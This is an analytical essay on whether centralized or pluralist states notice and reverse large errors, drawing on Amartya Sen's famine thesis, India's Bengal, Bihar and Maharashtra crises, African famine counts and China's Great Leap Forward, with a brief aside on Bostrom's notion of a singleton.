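# Centralized and decentralized states as evidence on how civilizations correct large errors

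## What is being compared, and what counts as correcting a large error?

Between 1959 and 1961 a famine killed tens of millions of people in China, and the government kept the policies that had caused it for about three years. In India, some three million people died in the Bengal famine of 1943, under British rule. After independence in 1947, India had contested elections, opposition parties and a free press, and it has not had a famine on that scale since.

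The contrast raises the general question of whether states that concentrate power notice, admit and reverse their large errors more slowly than states that divide it. The economist Amartya Sen gave the best-known answer. In *Democracy as a Universal Value* (1999), he put the Chinese dead at nearly 30 million and argued that the policies lasted because no opposition party, free newspaper or multiparty election challenged them. In his argument, China was a centralized state, where a person or a small group decides national policy and nobody can lawfully oppose or remove them. India was a pluralist state, with contested elections, a legal opposition and a press free to criticize the government.

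### Three things called decentralization

People call a country decentralized for different reasons, and the reasons come apart.

A state is pluralist if its citizens are free to vote the government out, organize against it and say in print that it is wrong, whatever powers its provinces have. In *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems* (1991), the economist Raaj Sah asks whether a federal system is better than a more centralized one. His examples are the United States and France, and voters can dismiss the government in both.

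Local governments can also hold wide powers in a country that allows no opposition to its national leaders. China is the clearest case. In the early 2000s its provinces, cities, counties and townships accounted for about 70 percent of public spending, compared with 46 percent in the United States and 40 percent in Germany, according to *The Fundamental Institutions of China's Reforms and Development* (Xu, 2011). Yet higher levels of the Communist Party appoint local leaders, rotate them between regions and decide who gets promoted, and under the constitution the centre can take back any of the regions' powers. Xu called this system "regionally decentralized authoritarian". In a 2025 book, discussed in China Books Review's *Totalitarian Gene* (2026), he prefers "regionally administered totalitarianism".

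Local power of this sort grew during the Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's campaign to industrialize China rapidly, which ended in the famine. The ministries in Beijing handed most of their factories to local governments, and by Xu's figures the local share of state revenue rose from 20 percent in 1958 to 76 percent in 1959. This suggests that devolution by itself does not protect a country from its rulers' mistakes.

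Finally, the world may contain many independent states that compete with and copy one another. Such a system can consist entirely of dictatorships. Under a democratic world government, by contrast, everyone would have a vote, but there would be no foreign country to flee to or learn from.

The contrast between China and India is evidence about free opposition. It does not support federalism as such, and it provides little evidence about the value of a system of states, since both countries belonged to the same one.

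### The steps of a correction

Correcting an error means noticing that a policy or value is wrong, admitting it, reversing it and repairing the harm. In a large state, information must also get from the people who notice the error to those who decide what to do about it. If any of these steps fails, the harm continues.

Noticing an error includes connecting the harm to the policy that caused it, which is harder than seeing the harm. A government that sees hunger but blames the weather has not noticed its error. Sen complains that commentators explain famines by the floods and droughts that accompany them, although many countries with weather as bad or worse feed their people.

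News fails to reach the top for several reasons. Officials whose careers depend on their superiors have reason to report success, and Xu describes how Chinese local officials in the Great Leap competed in exaggeration and lies. Censorship also keeps news from getting through. *State Food Crimes*, in its chapter *Democracies and Famines* (2016), describes a 1990 report by the free-expression organization Article 19, which studied China, Ethiopia and Sudan and named censorship as a cause of famine. The volume of information alone can have the same effect. According to Philosophy Now's *Nexus by Yuval Noah Harari*, the historian argues that totalitarian systems send all information to a centre that cannot cope with it. Sah adds that even honest messages lose content, because people cannot pass on every fact and nuance without distortion. This problem affects elected governments as much as any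 other.

Rulers who know a policy is failing must still accept that they were wrong, and they may do so in private long before they do so in public. China's leaders abandoned the worst of the Great Leap policies in the early 1960s. Sen wrote in The New York Review of Books in 1982 that acknowledgement of the scale of the calamity had come only in the previous few years, nearly two decades late and after a major change of leadership. A state can therefore reverse a policy without admitting the error, but people who do not know what happened can hardly ask for redress.

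Even after a state admits an error, it may fail to reverse it if its rulers do not care enough or if the people who profit from the policy can block a change. The philosopher Karl Popper thought this the central problem of politics. In *The open society and its enemies revisited*, Popper (1988) wanted to replace the old question of who should rule with a practical one: how can a state get rid of bad rulers without bloodshed? Elections let voters replace a stubborn government without having to persuade it. Popper did not claim that majorities judge well. He also thought proportional representation (seats in proportion to votes) served this purpose badly, because coalition partners share the blame and a party that loses votes may stay in office. Pluralist states, then, can also fail to reverse errors. But elections can prompt correction even before anyone votes. Sen argues that a government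 that expects to face voters and critics has a strong reason to act before people starve.

Repair is whatever can still be done afterwards, such as relief, compensation and rebuilding. It cannot bring back the dead, and it has other limits too. Sah considers an economy whose performance collapses once its accumulated capital, including skills and institutions, falls below some threshold. In such an economy, one bad dictator can push the country below the threshold in a few years, and the damage lasts for many years after he is gone.

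### How often, how large and how long

A government may err often or rarely, and its errors may be small or large, brief or long. For the harm done over a century, say, these quantities multiply:

total harm ≈ number of errors × harm per year of each × years until reversal

A comparison that counts only errors can rank states in the wrong order, as two hypothetical states show. The first makes ten errors in a century, each killing 50,000 people a year, and reverses each after one year, so 500,000 people die. The second makes two errors that kill at the same rate but takes fifteen years to reverse each, so 1.5 million people die, three times as many. If each of the second state's errors killed 200,000 people a year instead, its total would be 6 million.

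The formula is rough because harm per year seldom stays constant and some of it continues after the reversal. The formula also leaves out the loss from abandoning policies too quickly. Sah points out that fallible people reject good projects as well as accept bad ones. A government that drops every policy at the first complaint will lose some that would have worked.

The harm is also hard to measure. For famines the usual measure is excess mortality, the number of deaths above what normal years would have brought, which depends on what one takes as normal and which records one trusts. One estimate that Sen cited in 1982 put excess deaths in the Chinese famine at about 16.5 million, while Xu gives about 40 million. For Bengal, excess mortality comes to around 3 million, twice the official figure.

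Dividing authority can also limit the size of errors before anyone corrects them. Sah's argument for this resembles the case for spreading savings among several investment managers. Suppose that *n* people each control an equal part of policy and perform independently, with the same average result μ and the same variance σ². Their combined result also has the average μ, but its variance is only σ²/*n*. With a hundred such people instead of one ruler, the typical deviation from the average is a tenth as large. Under these assumptions, concentrated power produces the same results on average but with more variation, so a country may get a ruler like Lee Kuan Yew of Singapore or one like Idi Amin of Uganda.

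Defenders of concentrated power can reply that a society will choose its rulers more carefully when it has few of them. Sah accepts that selection by merit is better than bribery and nepotism, but he doubts that it offsets the disadvantage of having few rulers, since candidates learn to pass the test and nobody can foresee which abilities rulers will need. The weaker point in his argument is probably the assumption that officials err independently. A hundred officials who share one doctrine, or fear one superior, will make the same mistakes, so splitting authority among them gains very little.

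### Policy errors and value errors

A policy error is a choice that fails by the standards of the people who made it. A value error lies in the standards themselves, so the people who hold them see no failure in the result. The leaders of the Great Leap wanted more grain and steel, so the famine was a failure by their own standards. A planter in a slave society could look at his crop and profit and conclude that the year had gone well.

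Mass death exposes policy errors fairly readily because almost every government claims to keep its people alive, so critics can show that a policy failed by counting the dead, without having to win an argument about values. The same count may do nothing to correct a value error. People who place little value on some lives are not much troubled by their loss, and rulers who kill on purpose, as Stalin did in his purges, get the result they wanted.

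Many cases fall between policy errors and value errors. Sen wrote in 1982 that at least a third of India's rural population regularly went to bed hungry, and that an elite that would not in good conscience permit a famine gave this less visible hunger low priority. One could call this a policy error that nobody hurried to fix, or a value error about whose hunger mattered.

Sen gives a reason to expect pluralist states to correct value errors better too. He argues that public discussion helps a society form its priorities as well as press for them, and he credits it with much of the fall in birth rates in the Indian state of Kerala, which happened without coercion. But the people whom a value error harms may have no part in the discussion, as when slaves had no vote. Value errors can also last for generations, so the total harm may depend mostly on how many years pass before they are reversed,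 even where the harm in any one year draws little notice.

### Why the question extends to AI

Some people ask the same question about a successor civilization, meaning a civilization of AIs that takes over from humanity in deciding the future. One agent or many might rule it. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defines a "singleton" as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, one that can prevent any threat to its supremacy and control the major features of its domain. A world dictatorship would qualify, and so would a democratic world republic or a superintelligent machine that no one could thwart. A singleton may therefore contain free opposition and strong local governments, but no independent rival within reach. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form one. Nobody has observed a civilization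 of AIs, so people look for evidence in the history of states, the most powerful decision-makers whose errors we can follow over centuries. The writer Ramez Naam, for instance, holds that the historical evidence favours a world of many AIs over a singleton.

### Drawing conclusions from few cases

Even for human states, there is little evidence. Famines on the Chinese scale are very rare, so the classification of a single case can matter a great deal. Sen states that no substantial famine has ever occurred in an independent democracy with a relatively free press. One clear exception would change "never" to "rarely". Myhrvold-Hanssen (2003) challenges Sen's claim in *Democracy, News Media, and Famine Prevention*, citing the Indian state of Bihar in 1966–67.

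Differences in wealth further complicate the comparison. Rich states are more often pluralist than poor ones, and a rich state can import food, keep good statistics and pay for relief under almost any constitution. If we compared all pluralist states with all centralized ones, we would credit elections with some of the effects of wealth. China and India attract so much attention partly because comparing them avoids this problem. Both were very poor, and Sen judged China to be doing much better economically in many ways. But they differed in much else, and how they rank depends on what we measure. In 1982 Sen put life expectancy at 64 to 69 years in China and 52 in India, so ranking the two countries by survival in ordinary years gives a different result from ranking them by their record on famine.

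The choice of cases also limits the evidence, because scholars study errors that became disasters. An error that officials caught in its first month leaves little trace under any regime, and a list of catastrophes consists almost entirely of errors that people corrected late or not at all. Such a list is good evidence of how correction fails, but estimating how often it fails also requires the errors that officials caught early, and a secretive state may hide those too.

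Admirers of strong rule select the opposite cases, citing South Korea and Singapore. Sah replies that in the four decades before he wrote, the vast majority of developing countries had concentrated political authority and, with a handful of exceptions, had done poorly. Sen responds to the same argument with Botswana, a democracy with one of the best growth records in the world, though he considers its example no more conclusive than Singapore's. He says that very selective evidence cannot establish a general relation. That standard also applies to claims about famine.

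Following a single country through its changes of regime avoids some of these problems. Sebok and Berki did this in *Punctuated equilibrium through autocracy and democracy*, using 2,892 observations of spending categories from 155 years of Hungarian budgets. They found punctuated equilibrium, in which long periods of small adjustments alternate with abrupt large ones, and their results supported the hypothesis that democracies have an informational advantage. The method removes many of the differences between countries but not those between eras, and changing a budget is very different from correcting an error that causes a famine.

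## Do elections and a free press prevent famines?

Sen's thesis on famine started from the difference that independence made to India in 1947. In The New York Review of Books in 1982, he pointed out that India had had no major famine since independence, although droughts and floods had threatened to cause several. If even a fraction of the death toll from China's famine had occurred in India, he argued, there would have been "a storm in the newspapers and a turmoil in the Indian parliament", and the government would almost certainly have had to resign.

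Sen broadened the claim over the next seventeen years. In 1990 he wrote that no government could escape severe punishment for letting a real famine occur if the country had a relatively free press, periodic elections and active opposition parties. In 1994 he wrote that no substantial famine had ever occurred in a democratic country with a relatively free press. In *Development as Freedom* (1999) he wrote that "there has never been a famine in a functioning multiparty democracy". A claim about how one country avoided famine had come to cover all of history. Sen had also dropped the words "major" and "substantial", which would have allowed for small famines, and added the word "functioning", which later caused problems.

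### Why people starve when there is enough food

An election can make a government prevent a famine only if the government is able to, and Sen's economic work gives reasons to think that governments nearly always are. Sen's *Hunger and Entitlements* (1987) defines a person's entitlement as the set of alternative bundles of goods that the person can acquire legally. This set depends on what the person owns, including their ability to work, and on what they can get for it through production and trade. People starve when none of the bundles they can acquire contains enough food.

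Most of the poor own little besides their labour, so for them the condition is simple. A labourer who finds *L* days of work at a daily wage *w*, when a kilogram of grain costs *p*, can buy this many kilograms:

grain = *w* × *L* / *p*

If the price triples while the wage rises by half, the labourer can buy only half as much grain as before, even after a normal harvest. If a drought leaves farmers with no work to offer, *L* falls to zero and the price no longer matters. Famines therefore tend to strike particular occupations, such as landless labourers and herders, while other people nearby eat normally. In Bangladesh, people starved in 1974, a year when food output per head was at a peak.

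Sen explained the 1943 Bengal famine in the same way, arguing that wartime spending had pushed up food prices much faster than rural wages and that the food supply had not fallen significantly. Several economists and historians have since argued that it did. The dispute has limited bearing on prevention, because a bad harvest also kills through high prices and lost work, and relief can address both.

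One way to give relief is to pay people cash wages for public works and let traders bring in the food. Sen notes that this works when people lack money, which he calls a "pull failure". It does not work when traders fail to respond to demand, for instance because a few of them have cornered the market. Either way the sums are small, according to a rough calculation in *Sen on famines and democracy* (Daniel 2005), a blog post that accepts most of Sen's analysis but attacks the slogan. A famine that killed a tenth of the population would be very severe, and the poorest tenth may consume only 3 percent of national income. Famine removes only part of that consumption, so restoring it might cost 1.5 percent of national income.

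If relief costs so little, governments that fail to provide it must usually either not want to or not know that people need it. Daniel borrows some reasons from Peter Griffiths's book *An Economist's Tale*. Officials who control food stocks and know that a famine is coming can profit from the rise in prices. A government that asks for help early usually receives food, whereas one that waits until television shows people dying receives cash, which is easier to steal. A ruler who would help may never hear of the famine because his subordinates are afraid to tell him. In Malawi, by this account, the leaders of the Women's Movement prevented at least one famine by telling the truth when no other group felt able to.

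A free press deals with the last of these problems, and elections deal with the others because voters can remove a government that lets people starve.

### Bengal, Bihar and Maharashtra

In Bengal the press reported the famine late, and the starving could not punish the government at an election. Few of the poor could vote for Bengal's elected provincial ministry, and nobody in Bengal could vote against the government in London. The authorities never declared a famine under the Famine Codes, the colonial rules for organizing relief, and wartime censorship discouraged newspapers from reporting the hunger. On 22 August 1943 *The Statesman*, a British-owned newspaper in Calcutta, printed photographs of people starving in the city's streets. The photographs and the editorials that followed made the famine hard to deny in Delhi and London. In October, after people had been dying for months, a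 new viceroy, Lord Wavell, ordered the army to help distribute food.

Critics of Sen most often cite Bihar, a poor state in eastern India with about 50 million people, which lost much of its harvest to drought in 1966. In 1987 Sen counted the response as a success, saying that employment projects and wage payments had dealt with a severe threat quickly and effectively. Plümper and Neumayer (2007) judge it more harshly in *Famine Mortality, Rational Political Inactivity, and International Food Aid*. Registered deaths exceeded the normal level by 1 per thousand people in 1966 and by 3.5 per thousand in 1967, or about 50,000 and 175,000 deaths in a population of that size.

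These figures are unreliable. Tim Dyson and Arup Maharatna, who studied the famine's demography, thought the registration data too poor to establish or rule out large numbers of famine deaths, though they found that infant mortality rose more in the districts where the drought was worst. Jean Drèze, Sen's co-author on several books about hunger, regarded registered deaths as the least unreliable source. He saw "precious little evidence" for the common claim that nobody in Bihar had died of starvation. Even the highest of these figures is far below Bengal's three million.

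The response in Bihar was also slow. The central government at first refused to accept that the crisis was severe, because it regarded the state government as incompetent and out of favour, although the Congress party ran both. The state government then refused to declare a famine before the 1967 elections, when it had reason to hide its failure from voters. It lost, and the new government, which had reason to expose that failure, made the declaration. The election therefore first delayed the admission and then produced it. Bihar eventually received about 2.5 million tons of grain, roughly half of what the state had asked for, and most of it came from the United States rather than from the rest of India. Plümper and Neumayer think it hard to say whether India would have prevented a much larger death toll without that aid.

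Maharashtra, in western India, is a better case for Sen. Drought struck it repeatedly between 1970 and 1973, and by his account food output fell considerably further than in most sub-Saharan famines. At the height of the crisis in 1973, relief works employed nearly five million people, whose wages let them buy food. Food remained scarce, but it was therefore shared more evenly. Drèze credits good planning, the old Famine Codes, and pressure from political parties, the press and voluntary organizations. The Codes had also existed in 1943, but in 1973 people outside the government could make officials apply them.

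Dyson and Maharatna argue that some people died of famine in Maharashtra too, and *Famine in the Dark*, a 2025 World Peace Foundation blog post by the famine scholar Alex de Waal, counts both crises as famines. If so, independent India has had famines, but far smaller ones than Bengal's.

### Comparisons between Indian states

Three crises are not enough to separate the effect of newspapers and elections from that of foreign grain or good administrators. Timothy Besley and Robin Burgess (2002), in *The Political Economy of Government Responsiveness*, tried to separate these effects by comparing Indian states between 1958 and 1992. The states share a constitution and a central government but differ in how many people read newspapers and how closely parties compete. Besley and Burgess measured how much public food distribution and disaster spending rose when food production fell or floods destroyed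 crops.

They found that state governments responded more strongly where newspaper circulation was higher and elections were more competitive. After a 10 percent fall in food production, a state with median newspaper circulation distributed about 1 percent more food, while a state at the 75th percentile distributed about 2.3 percent more. Most of the effect came from newspapers in local languages, which poor voters and their neighbours were more likely to read. This is good evidence that newspapers and elections make governments more responsive, because the states compared were all under the same national regime. But the study measures how much food states distributed, which can rise without reaching the people in most danger of dying.

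More news does not always lead to better decisions. Daniel mentions that Senegal once had to return aid and apologize to its donors because exaggerated reports in the local media had convinced the government that a famine was coming.

### Comparisons between countries

Plümper and Neumayer start from the politics of relief. Suppose that drought ruins the harvest in one region. The government can buy grain elsewhere, which raises prices for consumers there. It can allow more imports, which hurts farmers, or it can pay for relief with taxes. All of these cost it support among people whom the famine has not touched. A government that cares only about staying in power therefore acts if

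support lost among the hungry + support lost among people who care about them > support lost among those who pay

Elected and unelected governments face the same trade-off, so a democracy may also let people die, but they differ in whose support they need. An autocrat can compensate the few members of the elite who own farms or businesses in the stricken region and leave everyone else to starve. An elected government needs the support of too many people to compensate them individually, so if it acts at all, it tends to send relief that reaches everyone. Foreign food aid makes the choice easier because nobody at home has to pay for it, but an autocrat can also divert the aid. In the North Korean famine of the 1990s, which killed between 600,000 and 3.5 million people out of 22 million, officials and soldiers took much of the foreign food, and the government cut off whole regions it considered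 unimportant to its survival.

Plümper and Neumayer tested the theory on 130 developing countries from 1972 to 2000, using reported deaths from drought and famine in each country and year. After controlling for income, population, civil war, rainfall and other differences, they estimated that each additional point on a seven-point scale of political rights was associated with about 54 percent fewer expected deaths. With the 21-point Polity scale, another common measure of democracy, the reduction was about 14 percent per point, and it fell just short of statistical significance in a simpler version of the model. Food aid saved more lives when a large share of the population was in need, and this effect was about four times as strong in democracies. The same model predicts substantial numbers of deaths in democracies that receive no food aid, which fits the history of Bihar.

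The raw numbers are less clear than the regression. Thirty-five famines in the sample caused deaths. The nine in democracies killed about 43,000 people each on average, and the 26 in autocracies killed about 82,000 each. Two famines dominate these averages, Bangladesh in 1974 with 1.5 million deaths and Sudan in 1988 with 250,000. Without them, the averages fall to about 17,000 for democracies and 25,000 for autocracies.

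The result also depends heavily on whether Bangladesh counts as a democracy. It had an elected government in 1974, but de Waal considers that government democratic in name only, and Plümper and Neumayer's data list the country as an autocracy. If it were counted as a democracy, the average for democracies would rise to about 190,000 and the average for autocracies would drop to about 25,000.

In this sample, democracies had deadly famines only somewhat less often than other countries. Slightly less than a third of the countries were democratic, so at equal risk they would have had about eleven of the 35 famines, and they had nine. The comparison may be unfair to them, since 23 of the 35 famines killed fewer than 1,000 people, and a free press is more likely than a censored one to report a famine that small. The sample also leaves out North Korea for lack of data. Still, it better supports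 the view that famines in democracies kill fewer people than the view that such famines do not happen.

Burchi and Tridico, in *Institutions, Famine and Inequality*, also find fewer famine deaths in democracies, in a sample of emerging and developing countries. Tests with other definitions of famine have found no systematic link between democracy and whether famines occur. When researchers measure civil liberties and elections separately, civil liberties are usually more clearly linked to food security. In both democracies and non-democracies, fewer people die of famine under governments that control corruption and carry out their policies effectively, although the data on this go back only to 1996.

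De Waal's post tests the role of the press more directly, by plotting famines against a score for freedom of expression that runs from 0 to 1. The famines in China and North Korea occurred at very low scores. Among the countries that scholars have debated most, the Sudanese famine of 1988 was the only one at a score of 0.5 or above to kill more than 100,000 people. The graph is consistent with the Indian evidence, but it cannot show that censorship caused the deaths, because governments that censor newspapers often do other harmful things.

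### Counting famines and counting years

In July 2025, the World Peace Foundation, a research group at Tufts University in the United States, published a count of 22 famines in Africa since independence. Thirteen occurred in closed autocracies, which hold no meaningful elections, and eight in electoral autocracies, where elections are not free. One occurred in an electoral democracy, which has competitive elections but otherwise weak institutions, and none occurred in a liberal democracy.

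These shares mean little unless we know how common each regime was. If almost all African countries had been autocracies for almost all of the period, almost all famines would have occurred in autocracies even if the regime made no difference. The right measure is the number of famines per country-year (one country in one year) under each regime. The study covers about 2,500 country-years, with about nine famines per thousand. The Foundation does not divide the country-years by regime, so we cannot compare the rates.

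If electoral democracies made up 5 percent of the country-years, we would expect them to have had about one famine at the average rate, which is what they had. If they made up 20 percent, we would expect four or five, and a single famine would be a good record. The zero for liberal democracies is even harder to interpret. If Africa had only 100 country-years of liberal democracy, the chance of seeing no famine at the average rate would be about 40 percent. The shares alone cannot establish the Foundation's conclusion that each step from closed autocracy towards democracy makes famine less likely, though it may well be true.

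War complicates the count further, because 17 of the 22 famines occurred during conflicts. War can both cause a famine and end free elections, so it may account for some of the apparent effect of autocracy. War is linked to famine outside Africa too. The World Peace Foundation's *Natural Disasters and Man-made Famines* attributes 36 famines since 1870 to armed conflict, 16 to climate or other natural causes, 11 to government policy and 5 to genocide. Critics of Sen's entitlement theory have pointed out that it fits wartime famines less well. The theory deals with people who lose the legal means of getting food, whereas soldiers and militias seize people's grain and cattle.

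### Four counterexamples and the word "functioning"

The largest famine under an elected government in recent decades killed about 250,000 people in southern Sudan in 1988. Sudan had a parliament and a relatively free press, but the government was fighting a civil war against southern rebels, and the war had prevented voting in much of the south at the last election. The government therefore lost little support by letting southerners starve, and it may have gained some among northern voters who backed the war.

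The 2002 famine in Malawi is harder for Sen to explain, because the government seems to have wanted to prevent it. Rubin (2008), in *The Malawi 2002 Famine*, finds that the country had pluralist institutions, a free press and a government that paid close attention to food security. He blames the famine on worsening relations with foreign donors, on whom the weak government was unusually dependent. Stephen Devereux and Zoltan Tiba similarly argue that Malawi had almost no freedom in its economic policy. A government can easily afford a relief programme that costs 1.5 percent of national income only if it can raise the money and spend it as it chooses.

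In Niger in 2005, the government failed to act. President Mamadou Tandja, whom voters had re-elected a few months earlier, told the BBC in August that his people looked well fed. De Waal's post reports the argument that the famine struck people who had little political influence. In north-eastern Nigeria in 2016, thousands died while help was delayed. The Islamist group Boko Haram destroyed food supplies and blocked aid, but the World Peace Foundation also blames the state, because the army controlled journalists' access to the region and its people had little influence on the federal government.

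One can defend Sen by saying that none of these countries was a functioning democracy. Brookings' *Democratic governance is critical to averting famines in Africa* makes roughly this argument, saying that most African countries are still consolidating their democracies. But the defense becomes circular if a famine is itself taken as proof that a democracy was not functioning, because then no famine could ever count against Sen's thesis.

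Daniel supports this charge with Sen's own examples. In *Development as Freedom*, Sen listed Zimbabwe among the poor but functioning democracies that had avoided famine, although Robert Mugabe had by then dominated the country for almost two decades. If Zimbabwe could count as a functioning democracy when it had no famine, it was hard to see what "functioning" excluded. The philosopher Chris Bertram replied that Sen contrasts democracies with one-party states elsewhere in the book, so he had probably just got his facts about Zimbabwe wrong.

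Sen's 1990 formulation offers a better defence because it specifies a relatively free press, periodic elections and active opposition parties, all of which can be checked before any famine begins. It is doubtful that Nigeria's north-east met these conditions, because the army restricted the press there, or that southern Sudan did, because many people there had no vote. Malawi and Niger are much harder to exclude as counterexamples. The claim that such a country has "never" had a famine is therefore probably false, but these exceptions, apart from Sudan's, were small compared with the great famines.

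A country can also avoid famine without elections, which is consistent with the thesis. Kenya did so in 1984 under one-party rule, and Daniel praises its record of preventing famine through long periods without democracy. He would replace the slogan with the statement that no government that cares about its people and controls its territory has an excuse for a famine. De Waal comments that relief under an autocracy is a privilege rather than a right, because the people cannot enforce it.

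### Must the voters be at risk themselves?

In several of the exceptions, the people who starved belonged to a minority that the majority could ignore. The best-known older example is Ireland, where a potato blight destroyed the main food of the rural poor between 1845 and 1852, and about a million people died. Ireland was part of the United Kingdom and elected 105 of the 658 members of the House of Commons, and newspapers in Dublin and London reported the hunger at length. But few Irishmen could vote, and the labourers and smallholders who starved almost never could.

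The government was able to feed people in the summer of 1847, when soup kitchens fed about three million people a day, more than a third of the Irish population. It closed the kitchens in the autumn and left the cost of further relief largely to Irish taxpayers. Lord John Russell's ministry, which was responsible for this policy, survived a general election that summer.

The United Kingdom of the 1840s was not a democracy by present standards, so the Irish famine does not refute Sen. It does raise the question of whose votes his mechanism needs. Letting every starving person vote would have helped, but perhaps not enough. If even a very bad famine threatens only about a tenth of the population, the hungry are a small minority of voters in almost any country. Their votes alone will rarely make a government act, so the outcome depends on what everyone else thinks of their deaths.

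Voters need not be at risk of starving to press their government to prevent famine, but they must either fear that they could be next or believe the government owes the victims protection. In India, according to Sen's 1982 account, the elite whose conscience would not permit a famine included millions of civil servants, office workers, educators and commercial farmers. Few of them were in danger of starving, but it was enough that they regarded famine as something their government must not allow. In a civil war, the majority may have neither that fear nor that belief. A free press can report that people are starving, as it did in Ireland, without making distant readers care.

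### Hunger that kills without a famine

Even where voters do care about famine victims, they may tolerate much larger numbers of deaths that occur more slowly. Drèze and Sen made this point with a calculation in *Hunger and Public Action* (1989). They put the deaths in the Chinese famine at 29.5 million. Then they considered how many people died each year in India who would have lived if India's death rate had been as low as China's. India's death rate was 12 per thousand and China's was 7, and in an Indian population of 781 million the difference came to 3.9 million deaths a year. The comparison is then

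29.5 million ÷ 3.9 million a year ≈ 7.6 years

About every eight years, then, ordinary deprivation killed more people in India than the famine had killed in China. The exact difference between the two countries' death rates hardly affects this conclusion. If the difference had been four per thousand instead of five, India would have had about 3.1 million such deaths a year and would have passed China's famine toll in a little over nine years.

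The calculation takes China as the standard, and China was unusually healthy for so poor a country. Measured against a typical poor country, India would have had fewer avoidable deaths, so the calculation doesn't show that centralized government is better. Sri Lanka also did better than India without a dictatorship. Sen compared the two in The New York Review of Books. They had about the same income per head, a similar supply of food and political systems that were not very different. Sri Lanka subsidized rice and provided extensive social services, and its life expectancy was about 66, compared with 52 in India. The food subsidies cost at most 5 percent of national income. India could have afforded something similar, but its voters did not force the government to do it.

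Elections and a free press tend to do less against chronic hunger than against famine because chronic hunger has no clear start, so it seldom makes news, and no particular minister is obviously to blame. It doesn't cause sudden panic in the markets either. Relief works can end when the rains return, but a programme against malnutrition has to continue for years and compete for money with things that more powerful groups want. Some of the deprivation also happens within families, where reporters and officials see little of it. After the West Bengal floods of 1978, Sen found that severe malnutrition was about 60 percent more common among girls under five than among boys. Burchi and Tridico find a similar contrast for inequality, since in their data democracy lowers famine deaths but has no significant effect on income distribution.

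Elections can also reward disaster relief more than preparation. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra (2009) compared disaster spending in American counties with the results of presidential elections between 1988 and 2004. Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on relief after a disaster but not for spending on preparation, although Healy and Malhotra estimated that a dollar of preparation prevented about fifteen dollars of later damage. The study provides little evidence about famine, because the United States is a rich country and the losses were mostly property. But the incentive may well be similar for a government that can either irrigate fields and diversify rural employment now or hand out food in a drought later.

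A visible disaster can sometimes overcome this problem. After its drought, Maharashtra made its emergency public works a permanent job guarantee for rural people. But such a reform depends on voters remembering the crisis and connecting it with a measure that prevents the next one. The press and elections most reliably push a government to address a harm when it comes suddenly, when people can see who is suffering and what the government could do, and when other voters think those people matter. Famine in peacetime usually meets these conditions, while endemic hunger, neglect of girls and the starvation of an enemy population often do not.

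## Why did China's Great Leap Forward continue after people began to starve?

China in 1959 had neither elections nor a free press, so nobody could make Mao Zedong abandon the Great Leap Forward. But this does not explain why he chose to continue it. He had reasons to stop, since his party depended on peasant support and he knew that famines had helped bring down earlier dynasties. Yet the policies that caused the famine lasted about two years after the first people died.

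### The false harvests of 1958

Mao began the Leap by defeating the colleagues who had warned against it. In 1956 Zhou Enlai, the prime minister, and Chen Yun, who was in charge of economic planning, had argued for slower industrialization. Mao attacked them at party conferences in early 1958 until both confessed to being too conservative. *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations* (Fan, Xiong and Zhou, 2016) describes how several cautious provincial leaders, including Pan Fusheng of Henan, lost their posts while Mao promoted enthusiasts. Officials therefore knew that expressing doubt could end their careers before any harvest had failed.

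Later that year the party merged China's farming cooperatives into about 24,000 people's communes. Farmers had been free to leave the cooperatives, but they could not leave the communes. The communes averaged 5,000 households, stored the whole harvest and served free meals in mess halls. Nobody earned more by working harder. About 41 million people left farming between 1957 and 1958, many of them to make iron and steel. The state had closed the private grain markets in 1953, so a shortage could no longer show up as rising prices.

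Local officials then began to compete in reporting impossible harvests. On 8 June a commune in Henan claimed a wheat yield equivalent to 15 tons per hectare. By 5 September officials in Guangdong were claiming about 450 tons of rice per hectare, dozens of times what a good modern field produces. All 22 provinces for which Fan and colleagues have figures exaggerated their output that year, Jilin by 13 percent, Sichuan by 100 percent and Shandong by 308 percent.

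The leaders in Beijing knew the reports were inflated. In November Tan Zhenlin, the vice premier responsible for agriculture, estimated the harvest for Mao at 425 million tons after allowing for exaggeration, and guaranteed at least 375 million. The real harvest was about 200 million. Mao believed China had more grain than it could use, so he proposed sowing less. The area sown with grain fell from 128 million hectares in 1958 to 116 million in 1959.

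Some people had the true figures. Xue Muqiao, the head of the national statistics bureau, advised his provincial directors to report whatever pleased the provincial leaders and to keep the real numbers in case Beijing asked for them. Villagers could see that food was short, and up to a million people may have died of hunger in 1958. Some village leaders still delivered grain that their people needed, because they feared punishment but also because they trusted the government to send food when local stores ran out, as it had in earlier years.

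### Lushan, July 1959

A few local officials reported grain shortages to Beijing in 1959. The central government expressed concern and told them to find their own solutions. Some months later, the officials replied that the problem was under control, although it had become worse.

Mao had some reason to distrust such reports. Village leaders had often understated their harvests to keep more grain, and the party ran campaigns against hiding it. From Beijing, a starving village looked much like one that was hiding its crop, so an honest official could easily be suspected of theft.

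Even so, Mao had begun to lower some targets and tell officials to be more realistic in the months before July 1959, when the party's leaders met at Lushan. Many of them expected to continue this correction. Peng Dehuai, the defence minister, wrote Mao a long letter criticizing the haste of the Leap and the false reports of high yields. Meng, Qian and Yared (2015), in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961*, call him the only senior leader known to have raised the possibility of famine, although Fan and colleagues point out that the letter does not mention one.

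Peng had criticised the Leap in a letter to Mao rather than in public, but Mao treated the letter as an attack on his leadership. He replaced Peng as defence minister and started a campaign throughout the party against "right opportunists", meaning people who doubted the Leap. Peng never returned to high office, and he died in 1974 after years of persecution. He had commanded China's army in the Korean War, so a county official who criticised the Leap could hardly expect better treatment.

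The timing of the purge made it especially damaging. The state collected grain in October and November, so after Lushan it still had about three months to lower the amounts it would take. Meng and colleagues think doing so could have reduced the death toll. Instead, procurement rose from 52 million tons in 1958 to 64 million in 1959, while grain output fell by 15 percent, according to Kasahara and Li (2019) in *Grain Exports and the Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961*. China also exported more than 4 million tons of grain in 1959, a record for the 1950s and 1960s.

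### The deaths of 1960 and the retreat

Many communes used up what was left of the 1959 harvest early in 1960, and mess halls that had served large meals suddenly had no food. Travel restrictions kept farmers in their villages, where they ate unripe crops. The old and the very young died in the greatest numbers. Fan and colleagues estimate that the famine killed about 4.1 million people in 1959 and 10.1 million in 1960.

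In Xinyang, a prefecture in Henan, at least a million people died between October 1959 and April 1960. Officials there persecuted farmers who resisted grain procurement and stopped refugees from leaving, partly to keep news of the famine from getting out. Mao learned of the famine there on 24 October 1960, half a year after the worst was over. That year, state granaries still held 16.5 million tons of grain.

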